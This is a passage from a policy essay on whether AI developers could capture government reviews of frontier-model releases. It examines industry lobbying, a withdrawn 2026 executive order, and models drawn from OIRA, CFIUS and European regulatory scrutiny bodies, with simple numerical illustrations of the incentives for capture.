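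Both networks backed many winners, but this is weak evidence of their influence. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, and 41 won, many of them in safe seats. Sledge calculated shortly before the election that AI groups had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The most expensive contest was the New York primary of Alex Bores, who had designed the state's AI law. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, and he lost. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulation. A year earlier, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* had argued that there was little evidence that even Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's committee and the model for these groups, had swung elections.

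Money may matter more for stopping legislation than for passing it. A federal bill must pass both chambers and avoid a veto, so any access to lawmakers is useful for blocking or weakening one, according to NDTV Profit. AI developers who wanted to keep a review body without a statute would only need to block legislation.

### Drafts that became weaker

Stronger evidence would link industry pressure to a change in the text of a regulation, and the EU comes closest to providing it. In 2023, 77 per cent of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI were with industry, according to a figure that Wei and colleagues quote. While the AI Act was under negotiation, companies sought a broad exemption for open-source models and a higher threshold of computing power, which would have applied the strictest duties to fewer models. Cédric O, a former French minister who had become an adviser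 to and shareholder in the AI company Mistral, lobbied for an exemption that would have covered the company.

Birhane and colleagues cite documents obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, as evidence that technology companies won weaker safety duties and special exceptions. They also point to the Act's accompanying code of practice, which the industry helped draft. Critics say each version was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional. This looks like corrosive capture. But European interviewees told Wei and colleagues that lobbyists also appealed to governments' wish to help local AI companies. A government that wants a national champion may weaken a rule for that reason, even without lobbying.

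#### The order withdrawn in May 2026

On 20 May 2026 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch President Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. About three hours before the ceremony, with some executives already on their way to Washington, the White House cancelled it.

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft of the order. Most of the draft concerned the government's own computer networks. Under one section, agencies were to design a voluntary scheme in which a developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model". If it did, the developer could give the government and selected partners access before release, so they could find and repair weaknesses. The National Security Agency would lead the classified work to set the threshold. The access period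 was 90 days, and the draft expressly ruled out any mandatory licence or permit.

Trump told reporters that he had postponed the order because he disliked parts of it and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. The rest of the explanation depends largely on unnamed sources. One official said that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI and crypto czar, called the president that morning without telling anyone and "derailed" the order. Sacks reportedly told Trump that some in the industry feared a voluntary review would become a licensing system. Another source said that Trump simply "hates regulation". Frazier and Rozenshtein write of "a few last-minute calls", but they name only Sacks as a caller and identify no AI company executive who objected.

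By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the case for capture is incomplete at each step. The draft's purpose, finding weaknesses before attackers do, is a workable account of the public interest. Abandoning the review was a move away from that interest if the review would have worked. Frazier and Rozenshtein think its benefits outweighed its drawbacks but accept that reasonable people may disagree. The industry's intent is even less clear. Sacks may have spoken for companies, for himself or for both, while the heads of five large companies had accepted invitations to the signing or were at least expected there. The timing suggests that Sacks's call had an effect, but the president already disliked regulation and might have needed little persuading.

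The text changed before Trump signed the order in June. The signed version allowed only 30 days of access, which suited the industry, but there was also a practical reason for the cut. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, had noted that developers released six models in a recent three-month span. At that pace, a centre that took 90 days over each model would have about six reviews open at once, while one that took 30 days would have two. The Commerce Department's testing centre is small and poorly funded, so officials could have shortened the period without any lobbying. Dated drafts with the reasons for each change would help to distinguish the two explanations.

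### The accusation that safety rules shut out rivals

Sacks had made the opposite accusation in October 2025, while still in office. After Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fears of advanced AI, Sacks, in a post on X, accused the company of seeking regulatory capture by frightening people. He blamed Anthropic for a wave of state AI bills that he said was hurting start-ups. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, he was accusing the company of entry-barrier capture.

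Amodei replied a week later in a public statement. He denied that Anthropic wanted to harm start-ups, many of which are its customers, and pointed out that the California transparency law it had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He also said the company would prefer a single federal standard to a collection of state laws.

The exemption is a good answer to the claim about start-ups, but it does not rule out an advantage over larger competitors. One of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues suggested that a big company may want the law to require what it already does, because its rivals would then have to spend money to catch up. Anthropic had published its own safety policy in 2023, so a duty to publish one adds little work for it. But a company that sincerely believed in such policies would also adopt one early and support the law, so we cannot tell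 which motive it has from its conduct alone. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. They distrust some of the accusers too, because companies have called a rule capture when they stood to gain from defeating it.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for barriers against competitors in recent decades, and that large firms have more often exploited existing rules. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared weak rules, which fits his claim. One thought AI companies were not yet seeking barriers because they had not successfully commercialised their products. Another said that regulation hardly matters as a barrier when training a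 model costs a billion dollars.

The first of those reasons is much weaker now. By October 2025 Anthropic was projecting annualised revenue of $20 billion to $26 billion for 2026, according to Transformer. The second reason is still plausible for start-ups, but it does not apply to a well-funded rival that publishes its models' weights. A rule restricting publication would burden that rival far more than a company that keeps its models on its own servers. AI companies are lobbying on rules about publishing weights, according to PYMNTS. Restrictions on publication are probably the best place to start looking for entry-barrier capture, although they could also serve safety.

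### Funders and advocates outside the companies

Groups other than developers also want to influence a review body. Ball thinks a central AI regulator would attract many of them, including schools, hospitals, banks, lawyers and media companies whose work AI threatens. In an early example, the Recording Industry Association of America spent $1.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2023, partly on the use of AI in creative work, Axios reported. A musicians' group might reasonably want a model held back because of how the developer obtained its training data, even if the model posed none of the risks the review was meant to assess.

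Advocacy groups can be just as determined. Days before the cancelled signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters of Trump urged him to make testing of advanced models mandatory. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger safeguards, spent over $1 million opposing two congressional candidates, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Such groups also help pay for research. The laboratory behind *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* receives grants from the MacArthur Foundation, the Omidyar Group's AI Collaborative and other philanthropic funders. Gifts from supporters of the research organisation RAND paid for the study by Wei and colleagues. Both teams disclosed their funding, which does not make their findings wrong.

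Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, regulatory capture has to favour the regulated industry, so a campaign by a foundation or a union would not count. Such a campaign could still distort decisions, most likely by causing needless holds on releases. It is also sometimes hard to separate industry influence from outside advocacy. Public First calls for strict regulation and looks like an advocacy group, but its donors include the head of a company the regulation would cover. A review body that recorded only its contacts with developers would miss arguments that developers made through outside groups.

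### Whether influence has changed a release decision

The evidence is weaker for claims closer to an actual release. It is beyond reasonable doubt that developers have access to regulators, since companies report much of this contact themselves. There is also good evidence that developers help set the policy agenda, although expert testimony cannot show what policy would have been without their influence. Draft rules in Europe and the United States became weaker after companies, or people who shared their concerns, objected, but it is uncertain how much the objections contributed. So far, the claim that a developer has persuaded a review body to clear a model it would otherwise have held is only an inference from motive and opportunity.

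The absence of a proven case is only weak evidence that capture has not occurred, because release reviews are new and much of their record is confidential. In Laffont and Tirole's model, successful capture also means that the reviewer withholds a report, which makes it hard to detect.

To detect a changed decision, an outsider would need to know what the reviewers recommended before the developer objected, what their tests found and what the body finally decided. Suppose reviewers recommended 40 holds and developers met the body's leaders about 20 of them. If 8 of those 20 holds became clearances, compared with 1 of the other 20, the difference would justify an investigation. It would not prove capture, because developers with a good case may be more likely to ask for a meeting. Because few frontier models are released each year, a body could take many years to recommend 40 holds, and a single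 well-documented reversal would probably be more informative than the statistics.

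## How central regulatory review offices work

Governments have long checked decisions before they take effect, though mostly their own. In central regulatory review, one office at the centre of government examines other agencies' draft rules. OIRA has done this in the United States since 1981. Designers of a release review could copy parts of OIRA's procedure, and its records give an idea of how much a small staff can review and how rarely the office rejects anything outright.

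### A draft rule at OIRA

An American agency usually publishes a rule twice, first as a proposal for public comment and later in final form, and OIRA reviews the draft each time. In 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sent OIRA a proposal to revise its 2024 rule on "open banking", the sharing of a customer's account data with other companies the customer has chosen. The 2024 rule generally prohibited banks from charging those companies for the data. Banks object that secure connections cost them money, and fees have drawn more attention than any other part of the revision, according to Mondaq's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 “Open Banking” Proposal To OIRA For Review*.

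OIRA reviews only "significant" rules. Each agency says which of its planned rules it considers significant, but OIRA can overrule it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA)* (2025) quotes the four grounds in Executive Order 12866, which governs these reviews. A rule is significant if it has a large annual effect on the economy or materially harms, for example, an industry, jobs or public health. The other three grounds are that it conflicts with another agency's plans, that it changes the budgetary effect of benefits, grants or fees, or that it raises novel legal or policy issues. The last ground allows OIRA to review almost any rule the president cares about.

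The economic threshold is $100 million a year. President Biden raised it to $200 million in 2023, but President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*. The Congressional Research Service still quotes the $200 million figure.

For a rule above the threshold, the agency must also submit a regulatory impact analysis, which estimates the costs and benefits of the rule and its main alternatives. For an open banking rule, the analysis might estimate what banks spend on data connections and how much of any fee customers would end up paying. An OIRA desk officer reads the analysis alongside the draft rule.

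OIRA then circulates the draft to other interested agencies and White House offices. Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, describes it in *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs* mainly as a convener that gathers what specialists elsewhere in government know. The Department of Agriculture, for example, can explain how another agency's rule would affect farmers. Sunstein maintains that long reviews usually mean another agency's concerns remain unresolved, and that costs and benefits are not the main issue for most rules. He concedes that his account is impressionistic, and he was defending an office he had led. Still, circulation seems worth copying in reviews of frontier models, since no single agency knows what a model could do to hospitals, banks and power grids.

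People outside government can request a meeting about a rule under review. Officials mostly listen at these meetings, and OIRA's *How To Guide for E.O. 12866 Meetings* warns that the office may cancel a scheduled meeting if it finishes the review first. According to OIRA's *Regulatory Review Disclosure*, the office must disclose all substantive communications with outsiders about the rule. For meetings, OIRA publishes the date, subject and participants.

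OIRA has 90 days to finish a review. The director of its parent, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), can extend this once by 30 days, and the head of the agency can request an extension of any length. An agency head who owes the job to the president may find it hard to refuse when OIRA suggests requesting an extension. Reviews typically take about two and a half months (Crews, *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*), but they can be much shorter when an agency is in a hurry. According to an article on Mondaq, it would not have been surprising for the open-banking review to finish within weeks.

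#### How reviews end

The table gives the results for 2025, based on Ballotpedia's monthly figures. These add up to 449 reviews, the same number Crews gives, although Ballotpedia prints a total of 450. January is listed separately because the presidency changed hands that month.

| Ending | What happens | January 2025 | February to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared without change | The agency can publish its draft as submitted | 0 | 22 |
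| Cleared with changes | The agency can publish an amended draft | 25 | 300 |
| Withdrawn | The agency takes the draft back, to revise or abandon it | 71 | 15 |
| Returned | OIRA sends the draft back with a letter giving its reasons | 0 | 0 |
| Statutory or judicial deadline | A date set by Congress or a court ends the review | 4 | 11 |
| Sent improperly | The draft should not have gone to OIRA | 0 | 1 |

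From February onwards, OIRA cleared 86 per cent of drafts with changes. It returned none, and Ballotpedia records no returns among more than 4,300 reviews between 2017 and January 2026. OIRA says it may return a rule for several reasons, including poor analysis and conflict with the president's priorities, but it rarely does. It does not need to if an agency that expects a refusal withdraws its draft first or accepts OIRA's changes.

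These figures are a poor measure of OIRA's influence. "Cleared with changes" covers anything from a corrected footnote to a much weaker pollution limit, and the count does not show whether OIRA, another agency or the rule's own drafters wanted the change. The January withdrawals are easier to interpret. Agencies also withdrew 67 drafts in January 2021 and 30 in January 2017, when earlier presidents left office. A new administration generally wants to reconsider its predecessor's unfinished rules, and central review is a convenient point to stop them.

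### Rules per reviewer

The Congressional Research Service estimates that OIRA had the equivalent of 58 full-time employees in fiscal year 2025, compared with 90 in 1981 and a low of 43 in 2015. The 449 reviews come to about eight per employee, but many of these employees do other work. A staff directory from January 2025 listed 62 people. Percentages from the Congressional Research Service imply that 21 of them belonged to the three branches that cover subjects such as natural resources, health and transport, 21 worked in the administrator's office or had no listed branch, and 20 dealt with statistics, privacy and information policy.

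Each person handled about 21 rules a year if the subject branches did all the reviews, or about 11 if the 21 unassigned people also reviewed rules. With 230 working days in a year, that leaves between 11 and 21 days of one person's time for each rule. The actual time is lower because desk officers also review the forms and surveys that agencies want to send to the public, and OIRA can have more than a thousand of those under review at once.

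An office can work at this pace only because others have done most of the analysis. The White House (2026) put OIRA's spending at $15 million in 2025 and planned $20 million for 2027. The Commerce Department's centre for testing frontier models has a budget no larger than OIRA's 2025 spending, although it has to run its own tests.

### An office that runs on executive orders

Congress created OIRA in the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980 to limit the burden of government forms, but presidents gave it power over rules. In February 1981, President Reagan's Executive Order 12291 required most agencies to send draft rules to OMB, with an impact analysis for the major ones. After disputes with Reagan's officials, Congress required Senate approval of OIRA's administrator. In September 1993, President Clinton replaced Reagan's order with Executive Order 12866, which limited the review to significant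 rules and is still in force.

A review office can operate quite differently under the same powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking* describes OIRA as a "gatekeeper" in its first twelve years, a "counselor" under Clinton, and a gatekeeper again afterward. Clinton's order remained in force during the return to gatekeeping, so a designer who copied its text could not tell which kind of office would result.

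Both Reagan and Clinton exempted the independent regulatory agencies from review because Congress had partly insulated them from presidential control. President Trump ended the exemption in February 2025 with Executive Order 14215, except for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. That May, according to Ballotpedia, OIRA completed its first review of a Federal Communications Commission rule since 1982. The open-banking proposal came to OIRA under the same order. If Congress gave an independent commission the job of reviewing frontier models, OIRA would probably review the commission's general rules, such as one setting the threshold above which a model needs testing. It would not normally review decisions on individual models, because its remit is rules.

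In October 2025, OIRA's acting administrator, Jeffrey Clark, limited reviews of most deregulatory actions to 28 days, and reviews of repeals of rules that are unlawful on their face to 14 days, as Epstein Becker Green's *OIRA memo on agency deregulation implications for health care* explains. Clark complained that slow procedure burdened the administration's agenda, according to The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025). He also pressed agencies to skip public comment on repeals, E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump’s deregulatory agenda* reported. Rules that add burdens still face the 90-day limit. If reviews of AI releases followed the same pattern, reviewers would have four weeks to decide whether to lift a restriction on a model and three months to decide whether to impose one.

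Clark left in March 2026 (Bravender, 2026, *Jeff Clark exits White House regs office*). By July, Mark Paoletta was acting as the administration's top regulator, and the Supreme Court had ruled that the president can dismiss the heads of the independent agencies at will, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline*. OIRA's reach thus grew considerably in eighteen months without any new statute, and a later president could reduce it just as quickly.

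### Scrutiny in Brussels and London, and a committee for single cases

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks the quality of the impact assessments behind the European Commission's proposals, and the Regulatory Policy Committee does the same for those of British ministries. Both have less power than OIRA. The entry for the British committee follows the framework the government introduced in 2023. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) instead decides whether a particular foreign purchase of, or investment in, an American business threatens national security.

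| | OIRA | Regulatory Scrutiny Board | Regulatory Policy Committee | CFIUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits | An administrator and about 58 staff | A chair and eight full-time members, four of them from outside the Commission | About eight part-time independent experts, with civil servants to support them | The heads of nine departments and White House offices, with the Treasury Secretary in the chair |
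| Who appoints | The president appoints the administrator, with Senate consent | The Commission | Ministers, after an open competition | The president appoints the officials, who sit because of their office |
| What it reviews | Significant draft rules and their analyses | Draft impact assessments and some evaluations of existing law | Assessments of rules with an effect on business above £10 million a year | Single foreign investments |
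| Power to stop | An agency generally needs its approval to publish | A negative opinion sends the assessment back, but the Commission can override the Board | None | It can pause a deal or impose conditions, but only the president can prohibit one |
| Deadline | 90 days, with extensions | About a month in practice | A target of 30 working days | 90 days, or 105 in extraordinary circumstances, plus 15 for the president |
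| What it publishes | Rules under review, results and outside meetings | Its opinions, once the Commission adopts the proposal | Its opinions and ratings | Annual statistics, with individual cases confidential |

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board can give an impact assessment a positive opinion, a positive opinion with reservations, or a negative opinion. After a negative opinion, the department responsible has to revise the assessment and resubmit it. A second negative opinion normally stops the proposal unless a designated vice-president of the Commission agrees to put it before the commissioners. In 2021, the Board twice rejected the assessment for a law that would make large companies answer for abuses in their supply chains, but the Commission proposed the law anyway in February 2022. Opponents could then quote the published opinions, so overriding the Board exposed the Commission to political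 criticism. The Commission can also omit the impact assessment when it considers a proposal urgent, and the Board then has nothing to review.

Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee relies entirely on publicity for its influence. It rates an assessment fit or not fit for purpose, and ministers can proceed either way. In November 2024 it published a "not fit for purpose" rating for the assessments behind the government's Employment Rights Bill, which was already before Parliament. The rating concerned the quality of the evidence, not the merits of the policy. The bill became law a year later. UK AISI is in a similar position because it cannot block a release. A published rating may influence a developer more than a government with a parliamentary majority, because the developer's customers can switch to a competitor.

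#### CFIUS and its clock

CFIUS began in 1975 as a committee that mostly studied foreign investment. Congress gave the president power to block deals in 1988 and expanded the committee's authority in 2018. It now handles roughly 300 filings a year, many of them short declarations that receive a 30-day assessment.

1. The buyer and the target company file a notice describing the deal. Most notices are voluntary, but some investments in critical technology require a filing before the deal closes.
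2. The committee has 45 days for a review. The intelligence agencies assess the buyer, while the Treasury and another department with relevant expertise lead the work on the case.
3. If concerns remain, the committee has another 45 days for an investigation, which it can extend by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances.
4. It clears the deal, agrees conditions with the companies, or refers the case to the president, who has 15 days to decide.

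The official limit for a case is therefore 120 days. Companies often withdraw a notice and file it again, which restarts the review period and gives them more time to negotiate conditions, because they usually prefer a delay to a referral.

A release review resembles the committee's review much more than it resembles the review of rules. It concerns one product from one company that is waiting for a decision, the most sensitive evidence may be secret, and the useful outcomes include approval with conditions as well as plain approval or refusal. The committee's analysis would also apply fairly well. It considers the threat from the buyer, the vulnerability of the business and the consequences if someone exploited that vulnerability. For a frontier model, the equivalents would be what attackers could do with it, how well hospitals or banks could defend themselves, and how much harm would follow.

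CFIUS normally cannot reopen a cleared deal unless the companies misled it or broke the conditions of clearance, which gives investors certainty. The developer of an AI model could hardly expect the same protection, because a user might discover a jailbreak a week after the model's release.

Single cases are also easier to politicise. In January 2025, after the committee failed to agree, President Biden blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel. Five months later, President Trump allowed it on conditions that gave the government a special share in the company. The new conditions may partly explain the reversal, but both men had campaigned in Pennsylvania, where US Steel has its headquarters. That August, during an antitrust review of a merger between two advertising companies, Trump reportedly phoned the head of the news channel Newsmax, who opposed the merger, so that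 the Newsmax chief could make his case to the regulator on speakerphone. Hindustan Times' *Inside Trump’s Takeover of the American Regulatory Machine* attributes this account to people familiar with the call. The Newsmax chief disputes it, and the regulator let the merger close.

Goodwin, a harsh critic of OIRA who works for the Center for Progressive Reform, argues in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* that central review of rules grants relief to whole industries, which encourages leading companies to lobby together. Exemptions for individual firms may instead set competitors against one another, and they give each firm something it could try to buy from an office-holder. Goodwin is writing about waivers from existing rules, but clearing one developer's model while holding another's would create the same temptation.

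### Reading an analysis and testing a product

OIRA is hard to copy mainly because it reads an agency's analysis of a general rule, whereas a release reviewer must produce or check test results on one product within weeks. A good economist can read an impact analysis and find many of its faults, such as a missing alternative or benefits counted twice. Reading a developer's safety report is much less useful. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed in all 20 attempts to break into a test network. The reviewer can check that there were 20 attempts, but someone has to run the model to find out whether it would have succeeded with better tools, more time or a more skilful operator.

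A review body needs more staff if it tests models than if it only reads documents about them. Developers recently released six frontier models in three months, a pace of 24 a year. One OIRA official in a subject branch may handle about 21 rules a year, so one or two people could review all 24 models if the work were only reading. Suppose instead, with invented numbers, that testing each model takes eight specialists 20 working days, which fits into a 30-day access period. Each model would then take 160 person-days and 24 models would take 3,840, which is the work of about 17 full-time testers at 230 days a year each. This assumes that releases are evenly spaced. If three models arrived in the same month, the body would need 24 testers at once.

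OIRA also works with an agency that has legal duties to the public. The agency usually has to publish its analysis, take comments on it and defend the rule in court, so an error that OIRA misses may still be found before the rule takes effect. A developer's unpublished test results go through none of these steps, and the reviewer may be the only outsider to see them before release.

Delay also affects rules and model releases differently. When OIRA takes an extra month to review a draft rule, the existing rule usually stays in force while the agency waits. A frontier model may have a launch date and customers, and a competitor may release its own model in the meantime. If the reviewers miss their deadline, the model either goes out before testing is complete or stays on hold without a finding against it.

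## Whether generalist reviewers are harder to capture

Livermore and Revesz, two law professors, think that a generalist office such as OIRA is harder to capture than the agencies it oversees.

They first reject two older defences of central review. One is that it makes agencies answer to the president, who speaks for the whole country. But presidents also respond to narrow interests, and review by OIRA is not review by the president, since OIRA's career staff often check the work of the president's own appointees at the agencies. The other defence is that agencies regulate too much and need to be restrained. But they can also regulate too little, and restraining them makes that worse.

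*The Anti-Capture Justification for Regulatory Review*, published in The Regulatory Review, summarises a four-part argument that OIRA is hard to capture. First, OIRA reviews rules for every industry, so an interest group gains less from courting it than from courting the agency the group deals with all the time. Second, other agencies take part in the review, and the group would have to win them over too. Third, cost-benefit analysis counts effects on everybody and follows professional norms that outsiders can check, so an agency that manipulates its figures risks exposure. Fourth, presidents have traditionally chosen OIRA administrators who know regulation well but have few ties to interest groups.

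### What a relationship with a reviewer is worth

The first part of the argument is about returns on an investment, so some figures can test it. Suppose a company cultivates a reviewer through visits, conferences and perhaps the prospect of a job. Its yearly return is

*n* × *p* × *V* − *C*

where *n* is the number of the company's cases that this reviewer decides in a year, *p* is the increase in the chance of a favourable decision, *V* is the value of such a decision to the company, and *C* is the yearly cost of the relationship.

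All the numbers below are invented. The company has four cases a year, and the relationship costs $300,000 and raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points. In a narrow body, one reviewer decides all four cases. A broad office assigns cases at random among 20 reviewers, so each reviewer gets one of the company's cases every five years on average. An ordinary case is worth $2 million, and a frontier release is worth $200 million, the same stake as in the earlier example of a three-month hold.

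| | Ordinary case ($2 million) | Frontier release ($200 million) |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow body** (*n* = 4) | Gain of $100,000 a year | Gain of $39.7 million a year |
| **Broad office, random assignment** (*n* = 0.2) | Loss of $280,000 a year | Gain of $1.7 million a year |

In ordinary cases, the broad docket turns the gain from courting the reviewer into a loss, as Livermore and Revesz expect, so a sensible company stops. For frontier releases, it removes 96 per cent of the return, but the company still earns back its costs several times over. The company would break even if the relationship raised its chance of success by three-quarters of a percentage point.

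Random assignment is also a generous assumption, because an office with subject branches like OIRA's would probably send every frontier model to the same desk. That desk officer would decide all four of the company's cases, which brings the return back to $39.7 million. The head of the office presents the same problem, because every case needs the head's approval. A broad docket may still make the head harder to capture, since the head handles many other industries and does not depend on any one of them for a later job. But it does not reduce the number of the company's cases that the head decides.

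A body that reviews only frontier models has a narrow docket, so it loses most of this protection. Hiring lawyers and economists instead of engineers does not change *n* or *V*. It could change the other two terms, though not necessarily for the better. A lawyer with no wish to work for an AI company would be harder to win over. But Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, expect officials at OIRA's parent, OMB, to find lobbyists' information useful because they are policy generalists, which would make *p* larger.

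### Other agencies, cost-benefit analysis and outsiders

The participation of other agencies is easier to reproduce in a release review. Suppose that three agencies must all agree before a developer can release a doubtful model, and that each has a 20 per cent chance of agreeing, which rises to 30 per cent if the developer courts it. If only one agency's agreement were needed, courting it would gain the developer 10 percentage points. With three agencies that decide independently, courting them all raises the chance that all agree from 0.8 to 2.7 per cent, a gain of about 2 points for three times the effort.

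Even 2 points of a $200 million release are worth almost $4 million, so some developers would still try to capture the reviewers. The arrangement is also vulnerable to competitors, who can get a needless hold by persuading only one of the three agencies. And if all three agencies follow the same White House, their decisions are not independent.

Cost-benefit analysis seems the weakest of the four parts. In Haeder and Yackee's data, about 82 per cent of the rules OIRA reviewed were not economically significant and so did not need a formal analysis. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Counterpoint* objects that, where there is an analysis, the method is easy to manipulate and so complicated that only well-funded groups can take part. The same article describes OIRA's culture as sceptical of regulation and strongly attached to economic efficiency. If so, an industry could benefit from the reviewers'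 outlook without trying to influence them.

Release reviewers would have even less guidance, because there is no settled professional norm yet for deciding which estimate of a new model's danger is correct. In the earlier example, a hold was right whenever the chance of danger exceeded 1 per cent, so an analyst who lowered the estimate from 2 per cent to half a per cent would reverse the decision.

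Livermore and Revesz rely on a tradition of appointing independent administrators, which they think a president would suffer politically for breaking. A statute could make independence a requirement, for example by barring anyone who had recently worked for a developer or held shares in one.

### What the records of OIRA show

Lobbyists evidently think it is worthwhile to meet with OIRA. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Behind Closed Doors at the White House* (2011) counts 1,080 OIRA meetings with outsiders from October 2001 to June 2011. Of the 5,759 people who attended, 65 per cent represented industry and 12 per cent represented public interest groups. In 73 per cent of the reviews that involved meetings, OIRA met only with industry. Rules that prompted meetings were 29 per cent more likely to change than those that did not.

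Stuart Shapiro, a former OIRA desk officer, criticised the count in *CPR Report on OIRA's Meetings Ignores Their Context*, published in The Regulatory Review. He replied that OIRA meets anyone who asks, and one former administrator, Sally Katzen, spoke of begging public interest groups to request meetings. He also thought that stricter and costlier rules naturally lead to more changes. This matters for the 29 per cent figure because a contentious rule will attract both lobbyists and objections from elsewhere in government, and the lobbyists may have had nothing to do with the changes. The White House (2023) later told OIRA to give potential participants more help in requesting meetings, but that guidance rested on the Biden order that President Trump has since revoked.

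Rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accounted for 11 per cent of OIRA's reviews but 41 per cent of its meetings. Shapiro attributes the difference to EPA rules having the largest costs and benefits of any. If that is the reason, lobbyists go where a decision is worth most to them, as the formula implies, however many other industries the office deals with.

The legal scholar Steven Croley faced the same problem of cause and effect in 2003. Haeder and Yackee report that he compared lobbying with changes to rules in the 1990s and found that most lobbied rules changed during review, but he did not conclude that lobbying was the reason. He also relied on the government's own tally of changed rules, which does not show how large each change was. Congress's auditors examined 11 rules in the early 2000s and found that for seven of them, at least some of OIRA's recommendations resembled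 what outsiders had asked for, though OIRA may have reached the same view independently.

Haeder and Yackee examined 1,526 final rules that OIRA reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Outside groups had lobbied on 126 of them, or about 8 per cent. Haeder and Yackee used software to measure how much each lobbied rule changed between the agency's last draft and the published text, ignoring punctuation and reordering. Half of these rules changed by 11 per cent or less, and the most heavily altered changed by 86 per cent.

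A statistical model then adjusted for differences between lobbied and other rules, and for factors such as a rule's length, its economic importance and how often OIRA had already reviewed it. Each additional group that lobbied was associated with 0.6 percentage points more change, and each meeting attended only by industry with 2.3 points more.

They found no statistically reliable effect for meetings attended only by public interest groups. This doesn't show that OIRA listens only to business, because the estimate for these meetings was 5 points, more than twice the figure for industry, but too imprecise to rule out zero. The Regulatory Review's *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking* (2020) mentions that public interest groups lobbied unopposed in only a handful of cases.

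The percentage of text changed also doesn't measure which direction the changes moved a rule. In one of Haeder and Yackee's examples, drug companies wanted more time before a rule on an asthma medicine took effect, and the final version gave them another year. In another, a union of administrative law judges objected to limits on its members' discretion, and a mandatory scheduling programme became a three-year pilot. Haeder and Yackee treat both cases as suggestive and say the association in their data may or may not be causal.

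None of these studies compares OIRA with an agency that regulates a single industry, which is the comparison needed to test Livermore and Revesz's claim. The small share of lobbied rules might support the claim if groups stay away because they expect to gain little. Haeder and Yackee think it equally possible that groups save their effort for the rules where lobbying will be worthwhile. Their finding that economically significant rules were more likely to attract lobbying fits the second explanation somewhat better.

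Even people who view the meetings more favourably accept that they can matter. Sunstein (2013), in *OIRA and the Public*, recalls that meetings had no effect when visitors just called a rule good or bad, but could help when visitors pointed out a provision that might be improved. Cattaneo (2022), in *Influenced or Influencer?*, reviewed the empirical studies and found little evidence of improper influence. Still, a company that can pay people to find such provisions will have more useful meetings than a group that cannot, even if everyone behaves properly.

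### Changes that leave no record

OIRA's meetings are public, but according to ProPublica, it routinely declines to release the changes it requests, the evidence behind them, or the names of the officials it consulted. An outsider can therefore see that a company met with OIRA and that a rule later changed, but not whether the two are connected.

One argument that central review makes capture easier concerns rules that depend on scientific work, such as limits on pollutants. *A Place for Agency Expertise* (Wagner, 2015) describes the careful procedures agencies use for these rules, including public comments, outside peer review and explanations of their methods. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) may then suggest dozens of intricate changes, some of them to the technical explanations, and most go unrecorded. Since technical language can conceal a policy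 choice, a concession to an industry may look like a scientific correction.

Sunstein sees OIRA mainly as a convener, and had written two years earlier that other agencies "may well be the driving forces" in a review. Wagner replies that the problem remains even if Sunstein is right, because those agencies' experts intervene outside the scientific process of the agency that wrote the rule.

Her reply seems correct about capture. If the request came from the Department of Energy, for example, an outsider still cannot find out who had been lobbying the department. As Livermore and Revesz argue, a company has a harder time controlling the whole decision when many agencies take part, but without a record it also has more places to get a sentence changed quietly.

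Changing one sentence in a release review can hide a risk from the decision-maker. Suppose the testers write that a model broke into a test network in 6 of 20 attempts and would probably do better with modest human help, but the decision-maker reads that the model showed limited capability under test conditions. Unless someone keeps the testers' version, nobody can ask why the wording changed.

### Committed testers with a neutral reviewer

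In a draft paper, *Optimal Agency Bias and Regulatory Review*, Bubb and Warren (2012) present a model in which the two kinds of reviewer work best together. They use it to explain why presidents appoint committed people to run agencies and then have a more moderate office check their decisions. They argue that finding problems takes effort, and that people who care about the problems put in more.

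The model is about pollutants and other targets for regulation, but it applies just as well to testers who look for hazards. Let *s* be the strictness of the restriction that follows when they find one. To someone who weighs the benefits of safety *k* times as heavily as the model's standard valuation, the restriction is worth

*k* × *s* − *s*² / 2

The second term is the loss from the restriction, which grows faster than its strictness. This person would choose a strictness of *s* = *k*. The principal, again a minister or legislature, has a *k* of 1, so it prefers a strictness of 1. The testers bear the whole burden of searching, and they search harder when a find is worth more to them. Suppose that the percentage chance of finding a hazard is 20 times what the find is worth to the testers.

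| Arrangement | Chance of finding the hazard | Strictness | Expected value to the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers with the principal's views (*k* = 1) set the restriction | 10% | 1 | 0.05 |
| Committed testers (*k* = 1.5) set the restriction | 22.5% | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| Very committed testers (*k* = 3) set the restriction | 90% | 3 | −1.35 |
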